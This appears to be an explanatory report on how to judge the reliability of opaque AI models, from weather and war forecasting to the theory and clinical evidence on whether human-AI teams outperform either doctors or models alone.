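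F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Anyone can confirm by hand that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map keeps neighbouring points apart if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its rates of change, is never zero, and a short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

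Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a typical map of this degree, the determinant is constant only if 1,329 equations hold, and each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. But people can know that the conjecture is false in three dimensions without knowing how Fable helped to find the map.

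Mathematicians explained the example afterwards. In Tao's version, the example comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same product. He still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step. The explanation helps mathematicians understand the example and may help with the two-dimensional case, which is still open, but the result was certain without it.

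### Outcomes that arrive within days

Nobody can check a hurricane forecast in advance, but within days it can be compared with the storm's actual track. Google DeepMind's weather model has built its record this way. In the 2025 Atlantic season it predicted storm tracks better than any other main model, with the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, 2026, the model again beat the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model gains about a day on average over earlier models, so its three-day forecasts are as good as their two-day forecasts.

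This is strong evidence, partly because of how it was produced. Each forecast is made before the storm arrives, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, calculated the errors for 2026. The forecast also does not change where the storm goes.

The record still has gaps. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports that the Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific. That hurricane, Isaias, came in October, so the comparison through September 6 included no Atlantic hurricane from that year. This made Isaias a useful new test. As Meszaros (2026) describes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.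 The storm came ashore in the western Panhandle.

A model that predicts a storm's path well also won't necessarily predict its strength well. DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecast on strength. The European weather centre's AI model did well on tracks in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than using the averages of past storms. Its developers have since introduced a correction that cut the error on the 2025 storms to a third of its previous size, but the correction has not yet been shown to work on new ones.

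An official also cannot judge from a model's good average whether to believe tonight's forecast. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, warning that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. But the model's predicted track jumped around at first, and Franklin thought the official forecast, which human forecasters adjust gradually, had settled on the right track sooner.

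### Outcomes that are rare, late or altered

Forecasts of war have few of these advantages. An analyst can check forecasts of local unrest against a few hundred outcomes, but wars are too rare for that. Suppose a model gives each of 20 countries a 10% chance of war next year, and two wars follow, the number the model predicts. If the countries' risks are independent, the chance of this result is 29% if the model is right and 19% if the true risk is only 5%, so the result barely distinguishes an accurate model from one that doubles the risk.

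Adding common events such as riots would make the record longer, but a model could predict riots well and wars badly, just as a weather model can predict a storm's track well and its strength badly. A two-year forecast also can't be scored until two years have passed, and by then the developers may have replaced the model.

Acting on a warning may also change the outcome. For example, a model might warn that each of 100 countries has a 40% chance of war if nobody acts. If diplomats respond to every warning and prevent half the wars, about 20 wars follow instead of about 40. The model then appears to have exaggerated the risk, although every warning was accurate.

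Rare failures cause a similar problem in systems that run every day. A machine that makes a fatal error in 3 of every 1,000 treatments still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 treatments without one. The software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Durán blames inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a back-up safety mechanism, all of which an inspector could have found without waiting for an accident. When a system's record is short, people have to rely more on evidence about how it was built and tested.

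### Evidence that links the model to the world

Even a pattern with a long record of accurate predictions may leave people with a false idea of what they are predicting. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well, though it wrongly had them circling the Earth. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through an opaque model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She argues that opacity by itself need not prevent understanding.

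Nobody can follow the calculations of a network that classifies moles, or of the one that classified faces. But doctors have long known that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they can test the connection with biopsies, so they could learn something about cancer from the mole network. Nothing comparable connects faces with crime, so the face network could easily mislead people about criminals.

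Sullivan argues that people still need to know broadly which features a model relies on, though not every step. She adds in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that people need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm. Some critics reply that her argument works only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining why something happens requires more knowledge of the model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions her comparison with the simplified "toy" models used in science and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it.

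Evidence about why a pattern holds is useful even to a forecaster who cares only about accuracy, because it can indicate where the pattern will stop holding. Suppose a model forecasts unrest from food prices, and research shows that high prices lead to unrest by making people go hungry. The forecaster should then expect the model to be less accurate in a country that starts handing out free food.

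### Checks that need no explanation

A track record is evidence only for conditions like those that produced it. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched the local doctors' best judgement. Watson may still have been right in those cases, but its American record could not settle the question. The obvious remedy is to test the model on data from the new hospital, which also catches many shortcuts that an ordinary accuracy test misses.

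An average can also hide a group for whom the model does badly. Ferrario and colleagues warn that this can happen even when a person and a model achieve synergy overall, as in this invented example.

| Patients | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (900) | 80% right | 85% right | 90% right |
| Smaller group (100) | 80% right | 75% right | 60% right |
| All (1,000) | 80% right | 84% right | 87% right |

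Separate results for each group would reveal the failure if somebody thinks of the right groups and each has enough cases. An accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points with 1,000 patients, but about 6 points with 100.

A hospital can test whether using a model does any good by running a trial alongside its existing practice. It could first record the model's output without showing it to doctors, so that the output cannot affect what happens to patients. It could then let randomly chosen wards use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those in the other wards. This second stage is the one equivalent to a drug trial, and it could expose a problem like the one with asthma, which an accuracy test would miss. An intelligence agency could also seal its model's forecasts and score them later, but it would then have to withhold a warning that might be right.

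Conditions also change after a trial ends, so somebody has to keep comparing the model's output with what happens. Ferrario and colleagues recommend recording incidents and updates, and deciding in advance what should trigger a new round of tests. Updates matter because the old version's track record may not apply to the new one. Google DeepMind and the hurricane center are already developing a successor to the current model. A season or two of storms will test it, but monitoring is much less informative for a model that forecasts wars.

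### The single case

None of these checks explains a particular output. If a model with a good track record flags a patient as high-risk, the doctor has grounds to believe it but can't tell the patient what in her medical records led to the warning. The patient may want to know in case one of the entries is wrong. Defenders of opaque models can fairly reply that the available explanations often don't answer her question either.

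*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" because it sacrifices accuracy. It argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. A model's benefit depends on how often doctors follow it. If an opaque model could save 100 lives but doctors follow it only half the time, it saves about 50, while an interpretable model that could save 80 and that doctors follow nine times in ten saves about 72. Trials are needed to measure how large this effect is in practice, since people's preferences for explanations have been a poor guide to how well they decide.

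Durán and Jongsma accept that people can have good reason to believe an output and still need to decide what to do about it. They describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first. The model's record helps them judge how likely an infection is, but they must also weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of late treatment.

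## When can a person and a model together beat both in theory?

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a doctor who uses a model more accurate than they are can improve by copying its answers. Synergy is harder because the doctor and the model together must also beat the model alone.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 patients in 100 correctly and a model 80. Their answers might fall like this:

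| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 62 | 13 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 7 |

If the doctor keeps every answer that matches the model's, 62 patients get a right diagnosis and 7 a wrong one. The other 31 are disagreements. Always choosing the model's answer in these cases gives 80 right diagnoses in all, and tossing a coin gives about 78. To beat the model, the doctor has to settle at least 19 of the 31 correctly. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would reach 93.

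Now suppose the doctor is wrong about the same 20 patients as the model, and about 5 more. The model is then right whenever the two disagree, so no way of settling their disagreements can get more than 80 patients right. A team can therefore beat both only if each side is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and someone can tell which side is right in those cases.

### How similar are the mistakes?

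Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the judgements of people and neural networks are in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four degrees, then had 145 people and five kinds of network sort them into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". A statistical program then combined two judgements of each picture, using the confidence of each.

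The program also estimated how strongly the two sides' underlying scores were correlated, after allowing for the right answer. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Let s_H and s_M be how strongly the person's and the network's scores favour the right answer, relative to their noise, and let ρ be the correlation. The strength of the combined judgement is then

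r = √[ (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ s_H s_M) / (1 − ρ²) ]

For two equally good judges, this equals s√(2 / (1 + ρ)). A pair is 20% stronger than one judge when their correlation is 0.4, but only 8% stronger when it is 0.7.

Steyvers and colleagues call a mixed pair complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, a different standard from synergy. Mixed pairs met this standard only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. With the correlations behind their prediction (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for networks), the weaker judge's score must be at least about 72% as strong as the other's if the person is weaker, or about 79% if the network is weaker. Under the same formula, it is easier for a mixed pair to improve on a single judge. A program that knows s_H, s_M and ρ exactly never does worse with both judgements than with the better one.

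Confidence helped the program identify which side was right. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the program used both sides' confidence and corrected for the categories each side tended to confuse, compared with 63.6% when it did neither.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes that a person and a model who are equally accurate can do better together than either alone only if the correlation between their errors is lower than their accuracy. A footnote limits this rule to accuracy near chance, but the paper also applies it to agents who are right 75% or 80% of the time. At 80%, the longer formula behind the rule gives a cut-off of 3.2, which excludes nothing because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The rule is therefore not useful for a hospital, where both the person and the model are usually much better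 than chance.

### No free lunch

The program that combined the picture judgements learned how much weight to give each side from pictures with known answers. Without such data, no way of combining judgements is safe, even if each side's stated confidence is accurate. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. In the theorem, two or more agents each give a well-calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a *collaboration strategy* is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no.

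- A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting.
- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular agent, as long as all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (When that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy may choose either answer, but it must always choose the same one.)

According to the theorem, every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any rule that makes real use of both a person and a model will therefore perform worse than the weaker of the two in at least one setting.

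A made-up group of 100 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Person's estimate | Model's estimate | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 33% | No |
| 10 | 33% | 78% | No |
| 35 | 78% | 100% | Yes |
| 35 | 100% | 78% | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 5 | 33% | 100% | Yes |

The person estimates a 78% chance of illness for 45 patients, of whom 35 are ill, and a 33% chance for 15 patients, of whom 5 are ill. The person is therefore well calibrated, and so is the model. Each is right about 85 patients. One obvious rule is to average the two estimates, and another is to follow the more confident one. Both rules answer "ill" for the first 20 patients, so they are right about only 80 patients in total. An estimate of 78% from either the person or the model is correct on average, but it is badly wrong for the patients to whom the other gives 33%.

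The table also shows two ways around the theorem. The first is to defer to an agent who is certain, which the theorem allows as an exception. If the person decides every case except those in which the model gives 100%, the two together are right about 90 patients. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which one side decides and the other only overrules obvious mistakes. The second way is to collect data on both sides' estimates and the outcomes. Anyone with such records would soon notice that patients with estimates of 78% and 33% are always healthy, and could then be right about all 100.

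It would also help if the person and the model made their mistakes independently. If several jurors are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a model trained on doctors' records make independent mistakes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee of synergy but does not show that synergy is rare. It also treats answers only as right or wrong. Averaging is safer in demand forecasting, where a small error is better than a large one. If a manager expects sales of 90, a model expects 120 and actual sales are 105, the average is exactly right though both forecasts were wrong. Peng and colleagues note that when errors are squared, the average is never worse than the worse of the two forecasts.

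### Counting the same evidence twice

Two sides can make similar mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of this. Each side holds a number of cues, which point to the right answer on average but are noisy. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already holds. A side's capability, τ, is the number of its cues multiplied by how informative each one is. The person adds up the two sides' evidence with weights w_H and w_A and chooses the answer that the total favours. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the person is right with probability Φ(r), where Φ is again the function that converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability and

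r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √( 2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ) )

Either side alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)).

A person with 40 cues and a capability of 1 is right 76.0% of the time when working alone. If this person ignores overlap and gives full weight to both their own evidence and the model's, both weights are 1.

| Model | Overlap | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
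| Weak (10 cues, τ_A = 0.25) | 0 | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Weak (10 cues, τ_A = 0.25) | 0.9 | 63.8% | 75.1% |
| Strong (160 cues, τ_A = 4) | 0.25 | 92.1% | 90.9% |

In the second row, the person already knows nine of the model's ten cues. Adding the model's evidence at full weight counts those nine twice, while the person's other 31 cues and the model's one new cue count once. The double-counting adds more noise than the new cue can offset. When all cues are equally informative, r is proportional to the sum of the counts divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 40/√40, or 6.32, for the person alone and 50/√68, or 6.06, with the model added.

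In the third row, the strong model's 160 cues include all 40 of the person's, so the best policy is to copy the model. But a person who has something to add can still make the result worse. At an overlap of 0.2, the person has eight cues that the model lacks. Ideal weights would lift the team to 92.3%, slightly above the model alone, but ignoring the overlap lowers it to 91.6%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same six researchers, describes the effect of assistance as the value the model's new information would have if the person used it ideally, minus the loss from using it badly. With the weak model and an overlap of 0.9, the new information is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the loss from using it badly is about one point. The paper cites experiments in which people treated overlapping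 sources as independent, and a study in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

### Synergy, impairment and automation

Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of capability and overlap into three regions. In *synergy*, the person and the model are most accurate together; in *impairment*, the person does best alone; and in *automation*, the model does best alone. A person who weighted all the evidence ideally would do at least as well with the model as either would alone, so in this theory impairment and automation come from how people use the evidence.

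For a person who ignores overlap and gives the model's evidence a weight of β, there is impairment if

τ_A < τ_H (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and automation if

τ_A > τ_H [ 2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ) ] / (4βλ)

Synergy is possible when the model's accuracy falls between the two limits. For the person who is right 76.0% of the time and gives the model full weight, an overlap of 0.5 allows synergy with any model that is right up to 81.6% of the time. At an overlap of 0.9, synergy requires a model that is right between 73.6% and 76.8% of the time. These limits assume that yes and no are equally common. When one answer is more common, as with forecasts of war, the regions of impairment and automation can grow but not shrink.

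Some distrust can help a person who ignores overlap. If the person gives the weak model's evidence half weight, the nine shared cues count one and a half times instead of twice, and accuracy rises from 75.1% to 75.8%. With the strong model, the same distrust lowers accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%. An instruction to trust AI more, or less, will therefore suit some uses and not others.

Reducing the overlap has no such drawback. At a given capability, a person who ignores overlap always does better with a model that has less of it. A bigger model does not necessarily overlap less. If models pick up cues at random from a common pool, the expected overlap is the share of the pool that the person knows, whatever the model's size. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training models to supply what people lack. In the unrest example, a model that estimated only what the analyst's contacts could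 not see might help more than one that forecast unrest more accurately from protests those contacts had already reported.

### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their theory to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person used either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both far weaker than current models. The researchers analysed 2,199 cases from 315 of these people, who had answered alone, seen the AI's recommendation and then answered again. Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

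| AI | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

GPT-4o was therefore in the automation region. The difference for Llama was small enough to be due to chance, so it was on the border between automation and synergy.

People seemed to give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. But the researchers measured that evidence by how often the AI got the same question right in up to 50 attempts, while people saw only its reply. Some of the apparent distrust may come from people not knowing how reliable the AI was on that question.

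The researchers also simulated a rule for settling disagreements, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. This recovered most of the loss, but GPT-4o alone was still slightly better, so there was no synergy. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the people, who could read the AI's reply and judge its reasoning.

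The experiment provides less evidence about overlap. One method estimated it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with about 0.20 in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. Another method reversed the order, giving 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. The data contradict the assumption that people ignore overlap completely, so the worked examples above show an extreme case. It is unclear how much people allow for overlap, because the estimate was about a third of it with one method and all of it with the other.

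### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record only whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were right, which gives eight patterns. They make no assumptions about cues or weights.

| First answer | Model | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
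| Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | Shared right answer abandoned |
| Right | Wrong | Bad advice rejected | Bad advice followed |
| Wrong | Right | Good advice followed | Good advice rejected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake corrected | Shared mistake kept |

If the person always keeps an answer on which both sides agree, there is synergy exactly when two conditions hold:

- the person rejects bad advice more often than good advice;
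- the person follows good advice more often than bad advice.

The first condition makes the team better than the model, because the team gets one more case right than the model each time the person rejects bad advice and one fewer each time the person rejects good advice. By the same reasoning, the second condition makes the team better than the person alone. If people sometimes change answers they share with the model, the left side of each comparison must also include the number of shared mistakes they correct, and the right side must include the number of shared correct answers they abandon.

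A doctor can accept most of a model's good advice, reject most of its bad advice, and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose the doctor from the opening example accepts 55% of the good advice and rejects 55% of the bad. The doctor and the model together are then right about only 79 patients, one fewer than the model alone. The model is right more often than the doctor when they disagree, so rejecting 45% of its good advice loses more cases than rejecting 55% of its bad advice gains.

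Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven studies of clinicians who diagnosed a case, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns follow from their counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Together | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
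| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Only the last three showed synergy. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians rejected good advice more often than bad. Campagner and colleagues call this a *dominance trap*, in which a much better model discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

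The counts don't fit this description well. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right at first rejected at least 85% of the bad advice. Clinicians went wrong mainly by rejecting most of the good advice. They wrongly kept their own answer 1,339 times and wrongly gave it up only 169 times, and in all four studies they would have done better by copying the model every time. The first condition fails when people reject too much good advice, even if they catch nearly all the bad advice.

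A dominance trap may still exist when people see the model's answer before forming their own. These clinicians always answered first, which probably made it easier to keep their answers. The studies also covered very different tasks, and five of the seven used a simulated model, so they can't show whether a stronger model would have changed how the same clinicians behaved.

### What the theories leave out

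Most of this work considers one person and one model, but in a hospital, a model may advise a junior doctor whose report goes to a senior one. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that in such cases the result also depends on who takes part, in what order, and how they combine the intermediate answers. The theories also mostly count every mistake equally, though missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. They treat people's habits as fixed, though a doctor may learn where a model tends to fail.

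The most important omission from Kong and colleagues' theory is discussion. In the theory, the person receives one number that sums up the model's evidence, which loses information. Suppose the person and the model have 40 cues each and share 20. Each is right 76.0% of the time, and the best possible weighting of their two totals gives 79.3%. If they laid out all 60 cues and counted each once, they would reach 80.7%. Weighting the totals can't match this because each total mixes shared cues with cues only one side has. Exchanging reasons can therefore improve accuracy more than exchanging probabilities, provided the reasons accurately reflect the cues each side used.

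Discussion can also produce an answer that neither side had. For example, a doctor suspects pneumonia and a language model suggests heart failure. While they discuss the case, the doctor mentions that the patient has just taken a long flight, and the model raises the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. A rule that only chooses between the two original answers cannot produce this third one. Ferrario and colleagues allow for such answers in their definition of a team's output, while Guo and colleagues state that their limits do not cover discussion.

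Most of this benefit is hard to see with yes-or-no questions, because there is no third answer to find. The closest example in the clinical studies is a clinician correcting a mistake that they and the model had both made. In the study of bowel growths, clinicians did this 245 times, but they also abandoned a right answer they shared with the model 173 times. The model's advice may have prompted some of the corrections, but a second look at the video could have done the same without it.

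## Do human-machine teams beat the better of the two in experiments?

On average, human-machine teams do not beat the better of the two. In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, a model alone, and people using the model. These experiments included 370 separate comparisons.

The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

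g = [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)] × (M_together − M_better) / S

M_together is the average score of people using the model, M_better is the average score of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher, and S is the standard deviation of the scores. The term in square brackets is a small correction for the group sizes, n₁ and n₂. If people with a model average 78% on a test, the model alone averages 80%, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about −0.2.

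On average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the two, person or model, working alone. They did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with a model would beat a randomly chosen person without one about 67% of the time.

| Comparisons | Average g against the better side | 95% interval |
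|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than the model | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Model stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The figure for creating comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true value could be zero, but the difference between creating and choosing is too large to attribute to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a model can take over the routine parts of creative work, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most of the choosing tasks, the person and the model each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

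### Which side was stronger

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how much the relative strength of the human and the model matters. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the model was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

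We can estimate how well people used the advice if we assume that they and the model made mistakes independently, and that people kept every answer on which both agreed. By this estimate, people settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly on the hotel reviews, less than the 69% they would have got right by always copying the model. On the birds, they settled about 86% correctly, more than the 61% they would have got right by always keeping their own answer.

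Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a model. That may be true, but the pattern would appear even without that difference. Suppose advice always leads people to correct five more answers than they spoil per 100 cases. Someone who starts at 81% accuracy reaches 86% and beats a model at 73%. Someone who starts at 55% reaches 60%, still far behind the same model.

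The review's choice of baseline also makes synergy look slightly rarer than it is. In each experiment, the baseline is the person or the model, whichever scored better, and that depends partly on luck. If the two are equally good and each average is based on 50 observations, the higher scorer will look about 0.08 standard deviations better than it is. This could explain part of the average shortfall of 0.23, but little of the 0.54 shortfall when the model was stronger.

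The results also varied enormously. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation between comparisons came from real differences between them and 2% came from chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what to expect in any particular hospital or forecasting office.

Most of the AI systems in the review were not generative, and all of them are now old. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the figures for it. The update includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the second effect to g = −0.20.

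The two reviews' intervals overlap, so they do not show that teams have become worse at using AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI's own score, so most of the recent experiments cannot show whether participants would have done better to leave the task to the AI. The update also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it largely misses the newest models.

### Learning from feedback

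People may do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn when the model is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea by re-examining the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (telling participants the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

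| Comparisons | Number | Average g against the better side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when people got no feedback and with uncertain gains when they did. When the model gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations become useful once people can learn which kinds tend to accompany right answers.

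This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the studies randomized which participants got feedback. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks at which people were already better than the model. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original review, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But this can't remove the combined effect of several factors, and the 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from at most ten studies.

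The beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows how the association could mislead. People who received feedback achieved synergy there both with and without explanations.

Feedback may also teach people to follow a better model, which falls short of synergy because it only brings them up to the model's level. In three studies with records of each decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually came to agree with a better-performing AI if they had useful signals to go on. Learning where the model fails takes more cases than learning to follow it, because a good model's failures are rare.

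Feedback is also slow or absent in many jobs where people want to use AI. A shop manager knows within days whether an order was too small, but a radiologist who misses a breast cancer may not find out for two years.

### Doctors who read a model's advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without a model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the model too little weight compared with their own reading, and they ignored the overlap between the two. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the model, and rarely to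 a radiologist with the model's help.

Doctors have since turned to language models, which can discuss a whole case in words. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that a language model improved their diagnoses by a g of 0.20 on average (interval 0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that an updated version, covering 42 studies up to June 2026, found a gain of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow bell curves, a g of 0.22 means that a doctor with a language model would beat one without about 56% of the time.

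The update nearly tripled the number of studies and hardly changed the estimate, so the average gain in such studies is now fairly well established. However, the gain is over doctors alone, so it is evidence of augmentation only. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

A stricter review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much less evidence. It accepted ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, and only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with a language model were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, compatible with almost any benefit or harm. In studies that also measured the model alone, doctors with the model did not always do better than it did.

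Individual trials have had similar results. An early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with the model, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is consistent with no effect. On the trial's main score, the two groups differed by about 2 percentage points, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

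A trial with a more recent model found a large benefit and a large remaining gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, written cases with images and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. About half of the participants then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could change their answers. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared two ways for doctors to work with an AI.

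In a third experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone and then again after seeing the answer of an assistant that cited medical sources. The paper does not compare the doctors' final score with the assistant's, but by its counts the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

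| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (Llama 4 Scout) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

All three showed augmentation without synergy. The models in the first and last rows are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between an assisted doctor and the best model working alone may now be wider on such cases.

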